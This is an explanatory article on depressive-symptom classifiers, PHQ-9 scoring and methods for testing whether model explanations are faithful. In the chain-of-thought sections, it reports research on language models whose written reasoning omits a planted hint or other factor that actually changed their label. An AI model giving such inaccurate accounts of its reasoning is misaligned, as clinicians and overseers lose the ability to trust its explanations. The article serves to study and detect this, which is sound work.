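# Extractive and abstractive explanations of depressive-symptom classifiers: their faithfulness and their agreement with clinical questionnaires

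## What does a depressive-symptom classifier explain, and what is the PHQ-9?

A depressive-symptom classifier is a model that labels text for depression or particular depressive symptoms. The text may be a social media post, a person's posting history or an interview transcript. Researchers build these models partly because many people with depression write about how they feel but never see a professional. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023), in *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, report that more than 60% do not seek professional support. The intended user is a clinician who must decide whether to follow up, and a label alone gives little basis for that decision. Many classifiers therefore also provide an explanation, either a quotation from the text or a rationale that the model generates.

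An explanation of a classifier's label can be wrong about what led the model to that label. Separately, it can fail to match the symptoms a psychiatrist would recognize or a clinical questionnaire lists. In depression research, the usual questionnaires are the PHQ-9, a nine-question form common in general practice, and the longer Beck Depression Inventory.

### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose someone posts, "I've barely slept since the breakup. I don't care about football any more." A classifier takes this post and returns a label. In Bao and colleagues' design, the label is positive if the post shows that its writer has at least one of 21 depressive symptoms, and negative otherwise. Other classifiers label each symptom separately, for example marking sleep problems as present and appetite problems as absent. To choose a label, a classifier usually computes a probability, say 0.91,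 and compares it with a threshold. The probability reflects how strongly the post resembles the positive examples the model learned from, not how depressed the writer is.

Researchers don't write the model's decision rules by hand; they collect texts that people have already labelled and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels. The model can therefore learn any pattern that accompanies the labels, including patterns no clinician would accept. If most training posts about breakups were labelled positive, the word "breakup" alone may raise the probability.

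Early classifiers used word counts, posting activity and similar features, and researchers could see directly how much each feature mattered. Most current ones are transformers, neural networks that split text into words or pieces of words and compute, for each piece, how much weight to give every other piece, so that "slept" has a different effect after "barely" than after "well". Developers first train a transformer on a large amount of general text, then either train it further on labelled posts or give it instructions and a few examples in a prompt. The label it gives a post depends on so many learned numbers that nobody can see the reason just by looking at them.

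Some transformers return only probabilities over a fixed set of labels, while others write their answer as text and can write an explanation too. Bao and colleagues trained one of the latter, T5, to write the word "positive" followed by the sentences of the post that indicate a symptom. They also built versions in which one model assigns the label and a separate T5 model, which took no part in that decision, produces the explanation. All their systems explain only positive labels, because the explanation for a negative label would nearly always be that the post contains no evidence of a symptom.

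### The nine items of the PHQ-9

The PHQ-9 is the depression part of the Patient Health Questionnaire, a form that patients fill in themselves. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, published its validation as a measure of severity. The patient reads nine problems, called items, and marks how often each has been a bother over the last two weeks:

1. little interest or pleasure in doing things
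2. low mood or hopelessness
3. trouble sleeping, or sleeping too much
4. tiredness or lack of energy
5. poor appetite, or overeating
6. feeling bad about oneself, or like a failure
7. trouble concentrating
8. noticeably slow movement or speech, or unusual restlessness
9. thoughts of being better off dead, or of self-harm

Each answer scores 0 for "not at all", 1 for "several days", 2 for "more than half the days" or 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 27. Mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. Kroenke and colleagues chose these cutoffs partly because clinicians can easily remember them. Items 3, 5 and 8 each cover opposite complaints, so a high score on any of these items does not show which complaint the patient has.

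The scale measures how often symptoms occur, and the invented post contains almost no information about that. If the breakup happened four days ago, "barely slept" corresponds to "several days" and a score of 1. If it happened three weeks ago, the score is probably 3. At most, the post supports 3 points each for sleep and interest, for a total of 6, which is in the mild band. The writer's real total could be far higher, because people posting about a bad week do not report on all nine symptoms.

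Clinicians can read a completed form in two ways. They can add up the answers and check whether the total reaches the standard cut-off of 10, or they can apply a rule based on the diagnostic criteria. Under the rule, major depression requires at least five of the nine symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. Item 9 counts towards the five if it is present at all. The two methods can give different results. Two answers of 3 and four of 1 add up to 10, but if item 9 is not among them, only two of those symptoms are frequent enough for the rule. Four answers of 2, one of them for low mood, and a 1 on item 9 satisfy the rule with a total of only 9.

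### How accurate the cut-off is

To test the questionnaire, Kroenke and colleagues had mental health professionals interview 580 primary care patients by telephone within 48 hours after the patients filled it in. The interviewers, who did not know the scores, diagnosed major depression in 41 patients. Among patients with major depression, 88% scored at or above a cut-off of 10 (the sensitivity), and 88% of those without it scored below 10 (the specificity).

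Despite those figures, a positive screen was right about major depression roughly one time in three, because only 7% of the sample had it. The paper reports that 103 patients scored 10 or more. Of these, 36 had major depression, 34 had a depressive disorder with fewer symptoms, and 33 had no depressive disorder.

Later evidence supports the cut-off of 10, though with somewhat lower sensitivity. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled individual data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. Sensitivity and specificity at this cut-off were both 0.85 when compared with semistructured interviews, in which a trained clinician follows a guide but uses judgement. Sensitivity fell to 0.64 against fully structured interviews, which lay interviewers can read from a script, and to 0.74 against a short scripted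 interview called the MINI. Negeri and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivities to the scripted interviews, which diagnose depression in a substantial number of people who do not have it. They also calculated that, measured against semistructured interviews, a positive screen would be right 23% of the time where 5% of people have major depression, and 65% of the time where 25% do.

The evidence for a cut-off of 10 is weaker than its wide use suggests. A cut-off of 10 gives the best sum of sensitivity and specificity against semistructured interviews, but the best cut-off is 8 against both kinds of scripted interview. Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to choose a cut-off by this sum, since a missed case and a false alarm do different kinds of harm. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports that the best cut-offs for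 the same 100 studies, taken individually, ranged from 3 to 18, with a median of 10. Half the studies had 28 or fewer people with major depression, so much of that spread is probably noise. Population and translation may also matter. For 12 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* lists sensitivities from 0.27 to 0.95, at cut-offs from 4 to 15.

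### Related instruments, and the difference from a diagnosis

The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without item 9. It has a maximum score of 24 and the same cut-off of 10. Researchers who run online surveys often prefer it because they cannot help a distant respondent who reports thoughts of self-harm. *Research disruption during PhD studies and its impact on mental health* gives this reason for using it. Wu, Levis and colleagues (2020), in *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9*, add that most people who endorse item 9 are not suicidal, so the item is a poor measure of suicide risk. They found that omitting it left specificity similar and reduced sensitivity minimally at most. The omission matters more for a classifier's explanation, because a sentence about wanting to be dead matches an item in the PHQ-9 but none in the PHQ-8.

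The BDI-II, the second edition of the Beck Depression Inventory, has 21 items. For each, the patient picks one of several statements of increasing severity, scored from 0 to 3, so the total can reach 63. It covers irritability, pessimism and crying, which have no item of their own in the PHQ-9, and it separates loss of pleasure from loss of interest, which the PHQ-9 combines. The classifiers of Bao and colleagues take their 21 symptoms from this inventory. Comparing an explanation in BDI-II terms with a PHQ-9 form therefore requires some matching of items between the two questionnaires.

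Both questionnaires record what patients report. The DSM, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, defines the disorder. Kroenke and colleagues used its fourth edition. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* notes that the nine PHQ-9 items also correspond to the nine symptom criteria for a major depressive episode in the current edition, DSM-5. The DSM requires most of the symptoms to be present nearly every day. When Kroenke and colleagues applied that standard to the PHQ-9, it identified only 37% of the patients with major depression. They relaxed it to "more than half the days", which raised the figure to 73% and kept specificity at 94%.

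A diagnosis also requires more than a symptom count. The symptoms must cause real distress or impairment, and Kroenke and colleagues expect the clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania. A two-sentence post contains almost no information about any of this. Bao and colleagues accordingly say that they use their models to look for markers of possible symptoms, not to diagnose.

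In *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, Levis, Benedetti and colleagues compared PHQ-9 scores with semistructured interviews for 9,242 people from 44 studies. They concluded that counting everyone who scores 10 or above as depressed substantially overestimates how common major depression is. For individuals, the stricter five-symptom rule also often gives a different result from an interview. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, a German population survey of 4,483 adults, found that only 54.5% of the people who met the rule also met the criteria in a fully structured interview, and only 37.9% of those who met the interview criteria also met the rule.

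Classifiers have the same problem when developers use the questionnaire to label their training data. Ahmed and Ahmed (2023), in *A Fast and Minimal System to Identify Depression Using Smartphones*, did this with phone-usage data instead of text. They put every student who scored 10 or more in the depressed group, about half of their 100 participants. A model trained on such labels learns to predict whether someone scores 10 or more, so its explanation can at most truthfully show why it predicted such a score.

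### Extractive and abstractive explanations

An extractive explanation consists only of words, sentences or posts from the input. For the invented post, it would be the two quotations "barely slept" and "don't care about football any more". An abstractive explanation is in the model's own words and may include things that are not in the input. For the same post, it would be "The writer reports insomnia and loss of interest."

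The abstractive sentence is easier to compare with a questionnaire because it already uses clinical terms, but it infers those terms from what the writer said, while the quotations leave the reader to judge whether they apply. "Insomnia" suggests a lasting problem, though the writer mentioned only the time since a breakup, and "loss of interest" generalises from one sport. Someone who has lost interest in football but still enjoys cooking and seeing friends might well answer "not at all" to item 1.

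Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, a study of explanations by general language models, that extractive explanations, which highlight parts of the input, cannot express background knowledge that the model used but the input does not contain. For example, a classifier might have linked sleeplessness and lost interest because the two often occur together in depression. Only an abstractive explanation could report that link. Bao and colleagues chose extractive explanations because suitable labelled data existed and they could score a quotation by its overlap with the passages that human annotators had marked.

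### Four properties of an explanation

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the model to its output. Siegel and colleagues take their wording from a 2020 survey by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, which defines a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Clinical agreement is how closely the symptoms and evidence it cites match those that clinicians mark or a questionnaire defines. Quotation accuracy is the share of quoted spans that appear word for word in the input.

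The invented post is enough to pull these apart. In every row below the classifier has given it a positive label.

| What drove the label | Explanation | Faithful? | Plausible? | Clinical agreement? | Quotation accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "breakup" | "barely slept"; "don't care about football any more" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "breakup" | "since the breakup" | Yes | To some readers | No, a breakup is not a symptom | Yes |
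| "barely slept" | "hardly slept" | Yes, in substance | Yes | Yes, for sleep | No |
| Both symptom phrases | The writer reports insomnia and loss of interest. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing to check |
| Both symptom phrases | The writer reports insomnia, loss of interest and feelings of failure. | In part | Yes, unless the reader checks the post | In part, nothing in the post supports item 6 | Nothing to check |

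The top row is the dangerous case because the quotations are exact and the symptoms are real PHQ-9 items, so a clinician who sees only the post and the explanation cannot tell that the classifier reacted to the breakup. The error would show up on other posts, for instance if the classifier flagged a cheerful post about a friend's breakup. Finding it in advance requires an experiment on the model, such as replacing "breakup" with "holiday" and checking whether the probability drops.

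The misquotation in the third row is possible only because the model generates its quotations word by word, as T5 does. A program that copies marked passages from the post cannot misquote it, though it can still mark the wrong passages.

Plausibility and clinical agreement are more closely related, but an explanation can have one without the other. A psychiatrist may agree that the post shows poor sleep and lost interest but still find the explanation a weak case for depression, because both are common for a while after a separation. A lay reader may find "since the breakup" convincing, although no item of the PHQ-9 concerns life events.

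Human approval of an explanation is generally a poor guide to its faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues cite 2018 work by Julius Adebayo and colleagues in which people sometimes preferred explanation methods that carried little information about the model's predictions. They also warn against treating human-written explanations as the correct explanation of a model's prediction, since several justifications may support the same label and the model may have relied on a chance correlation instead. This warning applies to the overlap scores of Bao and colleagues, who define explainability as the extent to which humans can understand the reasons behind a decision. That definition presupposes that the reasons given are the real ones. Overlap with an annotator's highlights shows only that the model and the annotator selected the same words, and it would be perfect for the top row of the table.

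Siegel and colleagues also distinguish an explanation that correctly reflects how the model decided from written reasoning on which the decision actually depends. A decision can depend on written reasoning only if the model writes the reasoning before its answer. The T5 model of Bao and colleagues writes "positive" first and the quotations afterwards, so the quotations cannot have produced the label, though they may correctly show what mattered.

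## How can the faithfulness of an explanation be tested?

Researchers usually cannot observe why a transformer chose a label, so they have no correct explanation to compare with the one they are testing. Instead, they change the input, or the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Most of these tests come from research on general language tasks, such as classifying film reviews, but they can also be used on depressive-symptom classifiers.

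### Removing the quoted words, or keeping only them

The standard measures for extractive explanations come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Both measures use p, the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the spans)

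sufficiency = p(full text) − p(spans alone)

If the model relied on the quoted spans, removing them should make it much less confident, so comprehensiveness should be high. The spans alone should give nearly the original probability, so sufficiency should be close to zero.

The earlier invented post reads, "I've barely slept since the breakup. I don't care about football any more." The classifier gives it a probability of 0.90, and the explanation quotes "barely slept" and "don't care about football any more". Removing these two spans leaves "I've since the breakup. I." and lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. The spans alone get a probability of 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Both results favour the explanation, because higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

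Suppose that a different classifier also gives 0.90 to the full text and 0.80 to the spans, but still gives 0.86 once the spans are removed. Comprehensiveness is only 0.04. Sufficiency is still 0.10, so a tester who calculated only sufficiency would have judged the explanation faithful. Perhaps this classifier ignores symptoms and responds to "breakup". Or perhaps it responds to both, and either is enough for a positive label. The explanation is incomplete in both cases, but it is wrong about the symptoms only in the first. A tester can also run the classifier on a harmless fragment such as "walked the dog". If that also gets about 0.80, the classifier gives high scores to almost any fragment, and the sufficiency result is little evidence of faithfulness.

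Comprehensiveness can also be negative. If the probability rose from 0.90 to 0.94 after the removal, the value would be −0.04, because the supposed evidence for the label had been lowering its probability.

Neither measure has a fixed pass mark, so DeYoung and colleagues compare each method with a random ranking of the words. On film reviews, they tested LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance by repeatedly altering the text. LIME's ranking scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for the random ranking. Without this comparison, a worthless score can look good. On a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, random words reached a sufficiency of 0.005 with a model that performed poorly.

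LIME scores every word but doesn't choose spans, so DeYoung and colleagues calculated these figures by taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaging the changes in probability. The film-review results also show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. The model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing, matched the human-marked passages better than LIME's scores did, but had a lower comprehensiveness, 0.129.

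### Papers define the same terms differently

A sufficiency of 0.90 can be excellent or terrible, depending on the paper. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, subtract the difference from 1, so that higher is better, and treat negative differences as zero. A survey of this very field, *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (2024), defines sufficiency as how well the model performs on the important features alone, and comprehensiveness as how well it performs on the remaining ones. With probability as the measure of performance, the invented post gives these values:

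| Definition | Sufficiency | Better when | Comprehensiveness | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | 0.10 | Low | 0.55 | High |
| Metzner and colleagues | 0.90 | High | 0.55 | High |
| *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* | 0.80 | High | 0.35 | Low |

The term "faithfulness" can also be misleading. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) uses it to mean the alignment between a model's explanation and clinical reasoning. This is clinical agreement, so a high score is no evidence about what the model used to make its prediction.

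### Objections to deleting words

Deleting the words an explanation cites can leave text that nobody would post, such as "I've since the breakup. I." A classifier has seen few texts like this, so its predicted probability may fall because the evidence is gone or only because the text is broken. Testers sometimes replace each word with a neutral mask symbol instead, but *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports similar scores for both methods on four small transformers. Another method, ROAR, retrains the model on texts with the words masked. This makes the gaps familiar, but the tester is then measuring a new model, not the one that produced the explanation.

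Deleting the words an explanation cites breaks the text, so it is better to compare the effect with that of deleting random words, which also breaks it. A tester can also rewrite the passage, for example by changing "barely slept" to "slept well". The new text reads naturally, but it adds evidence of good sleep, so the classifier's probability may fall by more than "barely slept" had contributed.

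Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, raise further problems with large language models. These models may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is removed, and they may refuse to answer when the text looks unnatural. The same input can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation that attributed the prediction to the removed words. A tester can measure the instability by repeating each run and making a few irrelevant edits. If deleting a comma moves the probability by 0.05, a comprehensiveness of 0.04 cannot be distinguished from zero.

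Sufficiency also does not track how useful a passage is, and cleaner editing would not solve this problem. Kamp and colleagues studied passages that people had marked, or that were derived from existing annotations, in six datasets covering tasks such as sentiment and hate speech. They expected a model to classify a text correctly more often when the passage alone nearly reproduced the model's probability. They found no such relation, and for some models they found the reverse. They also trained versions of the models to attend to the marked passages. On the datasets where this training had helped most, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the tenth with the best. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo but only 1 point for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure captures the influence of the surrounding words,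 and they rename it "contextual impact".

Part of that reversal is arithmetic, because Kamp and colleagues use the probability of the correct label. If a model gives that label a probability of only 0.20, the difference cannot exceed 0.20, but it can be much larger when the model confidently predicts the correct label.

Even so, results from clinical text support the practical warning. Metzner and colleagues took 99,125 passages that specialists had marked in cancer pathology reports and tried discarding those with poor sufficiency before training. For their stronger model, a lenient threshold raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy averaged over cancer types, from 0.617 to 0.620, and a strict one lowered it to 0.610. Both studies tested whether human-marked passages helped a model learn, so they don't rule out using sufficiency for the narrower question of whether the quoted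 words alone would have produced the label.

### Editing the post to test a written explanation

The explanation "The writer reports insomnia" is harder to test by deletion, because the word "insomnia" does not occur in the post. A tester can instead run a counterfactual test by editing the words the explanation refers to. If changing "barely slept" to "slept well" lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, the claim about sleep has little support. If changing "breakup" to "holiday" lowers it from 0.90 to 0.40, the explanation has left out the main reason. The same test works for quotations, but with a written explanation the tester must first decide which words in the post each claim refers to.

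Long explanations need several such checks. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) applies this approach to a clinical task by splitting explanations into single claims. It builds on work that compares a model's stated dependence on an input with the effect of removing or restoring that input. The model can also write the edit itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the explanation is an edited input that should reverse the model's label, and the flip rate is the share of edits that do.

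Another test uses the explanation as a new input. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds an input from the stated reasons and checks whether the label stays the same. This is the nearest equivalent of sufficiency for written explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), a model answers from the explanation alone, then answers again after the explanation is minimally edited to support another answer. For depression, "The writer reports insomnia and loss of interest" would be a poor substitute for the post because it reads like a clinical note. A classifier trained on first-person posts might give it a low probability of depression for that reason alone.

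### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues also introduced a test that doesn't require interpreting the original explanation. They used it on models that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answers "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. When the tester inserts "blue" before the second "suit", the answer changes to "contradiction", but the new explanation is "A man is not a tall person." This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

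The researchers looked for inserted words that changed the model's prediction but were not mentioned in its explanation. They used a trained editing model and, separately, random adjectives and adverbs, trying four words at each of four positions. With both methods combined, they found such a word for up to 59% of test examples, depending on the model and dataset. They warn against treating this figure as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. The test covers only reasons for changed predictions, and an explanation may pass because the search missed the relevant words. The inserted word might also act indirectly, by changing how the model weighs the rest of the text.

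Depression classifiers complicate this test in two ways. First, Bao and colleagues' systems explain only positive labels, so the insertion must turn a negative post into a positive one. Second, an explanation may paraphrase the inserted word. Suppose "Slept late after the party" becomes positive when "party" is changed to "lonely party". An explanation that mentions only sleep fails the test. One that mentions "social isolation" does report the reason, but a program that searches for the exact word "lonely" would count it as a failure too. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no paraphrases, but their models had learned from everyday human explanations, whereas clinical rationales paraphrase by design.

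Siegel and colleagues point out that the insertion test also has a loophole, since a model could always pass it by copying its whole input into the explanation. They also object to counting only changed labels, because this treats a shift in predicted probability from 49% to 51% as important but ignores one from 1% to 49%.

The correlational counterfactual test checks whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. It measures the effect of inserting a word by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the labels. For example, if an inserted word lowers the probability of the positive label from 0.90 to 0.35 and raises that of the negative label from 0.10 to 0.65, the distance is (0.55 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.55. The test repeats this for many inserted words and calculates the correlation between each word's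 effect and whether the explanation mentions it, scored as 1 or 0.

Suppose four inserted words have effects of 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.00. If the explanations mention only the two most influential words, the correlation between effects and mentions is 0.97. If they mention only the words with effects of 0.50 and 0.10, it falls to 0.24. Explanations that mention all four get no credit, because the correlation can't be calculated when the mentions don't vary.

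The choice of test can reverse a conclusion about which explanations are more faithful. The largest Llama 2 model's explanations left out a decisive word in 24% of cases on a set of common-sense questions, compared with 29% on the sentence task above. But the correlation was far worse on the common-sense questions, at 0.08 compared with 0.41, because the explanations repeated so much of the question that mentioning a word was little evidence that it had affected the answer.

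Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) show in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* that the correlation still depends on which words the tester inserts. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the words that change the label and 20% of those that don't. If half of the insertions change the label, the correlation between changes and mentions is 0.60. If only a tenth do, it is 0.41, although the explanations are no less informative. Their proposed measure, F-AUROC, is based on the two percentages, so it is 0.80 in both cases. They calculate it from explanations of different lengths, which they obtain by asking the model to be concise or comprehensive.

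The insertion tests also work for extractive explanations, because a quotation that includes the inserted word counts as a mention. They could therefore be used to compare extractive and abstractive explanations directly.

### Changing the reasoning before the label

Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a label. A tester can alter this reasoning. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes four ways to do this that Tamera Lanham and colleagues devised.

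Suppose the model writes, "The writer barely sleeps. The writer has lost interest in a hobby. These are two symptoms of depression," and then answers "positive". The tester can:

- cut the reasoning off after the first sentence and ask for the label
- insert a mistake, such as "The writer sleeps well", and let the model continue
- replace all the reasoning with dots
- reword the beginning and let the model continue

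If the label stays the same when the reasoning is cut, given a mistake or replaced with dots, this suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful, because the label apparently did not depend on it. A label that changes when the reasoning is only reworded also counts against faithfulness, because the content stayed the same.

An unchanged label is limited evidence of unfaithfulness, because the post is still in the prompt and the model may have based its label on the symptoms described there. Parcalabescu and Frank note that chains of thought improved performance only marginally in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, so the models often didn't need them. A model can produce its label without using its written reasoning, even when that reasoning correctly describes which symptoms mattered.

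Miles Turpin and colleagues used a different intervention, adding a misleading hint to the prompt. In a depression test, the hint might be "The referring doctor suspects depression." If the hint changes the label but the model's reasoning doesn't mention it, the explanation fails the test. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise that the hint influenced it, and so cannot be expected to report it. In that case the omission would not be deceptive, but the explanation would still leave out what changed the label.

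### Predicting the model's answers to other inputs

An explanation that is informative about how a model decides should help an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs. In a test of this property, called simulatability, the observer (a person or another language model) sees an input, the model's answer and a related input, and predicts the model's answer to the related input. The observer then predicts again after seeing the explanation.

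Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use two formulas:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A negative value means that the explanations misled the observers.

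Mayne and colleagues also addressed the problem of unnatural text by using pairs of real records that differed in at most two features, such as two heart patients of different ages. Earlier tests often changed a single feature or had a language model invent the variations, which could produce medically inconsistent patients. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs, explanations gave a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers. This comparison matters because any sensible text about heart disease might help an observer guess the answers, even if it did not describe the model being tested.

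Social media posts have no table of features, so a similar test for depression would need pairs of posts that annotators had marked with nearly the same symptoms. The score would depend on the choice of pairs and the choice of observer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave the same explanations to a weaker and a stronger language model. The explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 0.31 on average and the stronger model's by about 0.15, because the stronger model already predicted well without them. Gains also varied with how the researchers had altered the questions. Simulatability scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same observers and the same kind of questions.

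### Do the tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these measure only self-consistency, a weaker property than faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other and don't examine the computation that produces them. One process inside the model could choose the label while a separate one produced an explanation that happened to match it on every edit the tester tried. Self-consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. They also ran several of the tests on the same 11 models and 5 tasks, and the results differed widely between tests.

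Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, comes closer to testing the model's computation. It hides different combinations of input words to estimate how much each word contributed to the label and how much it contributed to the explanation. If "breakup" contributed most to the label but "barely slept" contributed most to the explanation, the score is low. Parcalabescu and Frank still call this a measure of self-consistency rather than faithfulness.

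Siegel and colleagues reply that an intervention reveals something about the model's real reasoning. If changing a word changes the output, the output depends on that word, and a tester can check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. They add that examining a model's internal activity doesn't guarantee an accurate account of its reasoning either. One such method was said to detect whether a model "knows" a statement is untrue, but later work found that it often picked up unrelated features.

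Siegel and colleagues' reply is largely adequate for a clinician who wants to know whether the label depended on the sleep complaint. It justifies trusting a failed test more than a passed one, because a failure shows that the explanation left out a decisive word, while a pass covers only the edits that testers tried. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training models to describe themselves accurately, which they treat as a kind of self-consistency. If developers trained a model on the same kinds of edits that testers use, a pass would be even weaker evidence about other edits.

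Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, evaluated these tests on models whose reasons for answering they had set. For example, they altered one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only for the first. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and guessing would achieve this half the time. None of the seven tests was significantly better than guessing in all eight combinations of four tasks and two models. The most reliable test, rewording the chain of thought, was significantly better in five. The word-insertion test scored 0.000 throughout.

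The zero understates how well the word-insertion test works, because the test gives only a pass or a fail. Two explanations therefore often tie, and Zaman and Srivastava's formula counts a tie as an error. When they measured the change in probability instead of whether the answer changed, the score for the test that cuts off the reasoning rose from 0.030 to 0.752 on fact-checking with one model. With the other model, the same probability-based test scored only 0.416. On one of the four tasks, their alterations often did not have the intended effect, so those results are less reliable. It is safest to use probabilities where they are available and to run more than one kind of test.

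Some commercial models return text without probabilities, which often limits the tests that can be run on them. For these models, Siegel and colleagues' 2025 paper offers a version of the correlation based only on whether the label changes. Its results closely tracked those of the original.

| Test | Applies to | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Spans | Label probabilities for edited inputs |
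| Masking words and retraining (ROAR) | Spans | Training data and the ability to retrain the model |
| Rebuilding the input from the explanation | Written explanations | Labels for new inputs |
| Changes to the chain of thought | Written reasoning that precedes the label | Ability to alter the reasoning and let the model continue; probabilities for finer scores |
| CC-SHAP | Written explanations | Probabilities of the generated words, over many partly hidden inputs |
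| Counterfactual edits | Both | Labels for edited inputs; probabilities show smaller effects |
| Word insertion | Both, though designed for written explanations | Labels and new explanations for edited inputs |
| Correlation between effect and mention | Both, though designed for written explanations | As for word insertion, plus label probabilities in the original version |
| Simulatability | Both | Labels for related inputs, and people or another model to make predictions |

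## Do highlighted spans show what the classifier used?

A highlighted span is good evidence about a classifier only if the classifier helped produce it. In some systems, the span is the only text the final model receives. In others, a second model picks the span without access to the classifier, so even an exact quotation would match what the classifier used only by chance. Researchers obtain spans in five main ways, and each links the span to the label differently.

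### Attention weights

Many depression classifiers contain an attention layer, which gives every word, sentence or post a weight and computes a weighted average. The weights add up to 1, so a weight of 0.6 on "slept" means the word makes up 60% of the total weight, though not necessarily 60% of the evidence. *Explainable depression detection with multi-aspect features using a hybrid deep learning model* (Zogan, Razzak and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier of Twitter users with one such layer for the words in each tweet and another for the tweets, and presents the weights as the explanation.

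However, the layer averages vectors, which are lists of numbers that earlier layers computed for each word. In a transformer, the vector at one word can contain information from every other word, so the vector at "slept" might mostly carry information about the breakup. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, consider heatmaps of attention weights misleading for this reason. A weight also has no sign, so a heavily weighted word may have lowered the probability of depression.

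*Detecting mental disorder on social media* (2024) describes a system that also uses ChatGPT to reword an attention-based explanation for clinicians and users. ChatGPT takes no part in the classification, so its rewording can only preserve or distort the information in the attention weights.

### LIME

LIME needs no access to a classifier's internal numbers, only its outputs. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016. *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* lists it among the most common explanation methods in the field, together with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the words of the input. For a single post, LIME works as follows:

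1. It makes many copies of the post, each with a random set of words missing.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. It fits a simple formula in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount.
5. It highlights the words with the largest amounts.

Every amount comes from the classifier's behaviour, so LIME's spans have a real link to the label. The formula in step 4 is the weak point. Suppose a classifier gives the invented post about the breakup a probability of 0.90. The probability is 0.88 if either symptom phrase is removed alone and 0.20 if both are removed. If all four versions count equally, the best additive formula gives each phrase 0.35 and predicts an impossible probability of 1.065 for the full post. A clinician who saw the 0.35 would expect the post to score much lower without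 the sleep complaint, but it would still get 0.88.

A tester can check the formula with R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that it reproduces. R² is 0.69 in this example but can be much lower. *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection in connected healthcare*, which used LIME on network traffic instead of text, reports an average of 0.33. LIME's ranking was still informative there, because replacing its top feature lowered the predicted probability by 0.382, compared with 0.091 for a random feature. LIME can therefore pick out the right words even when the amounts it gives them are unreliable.

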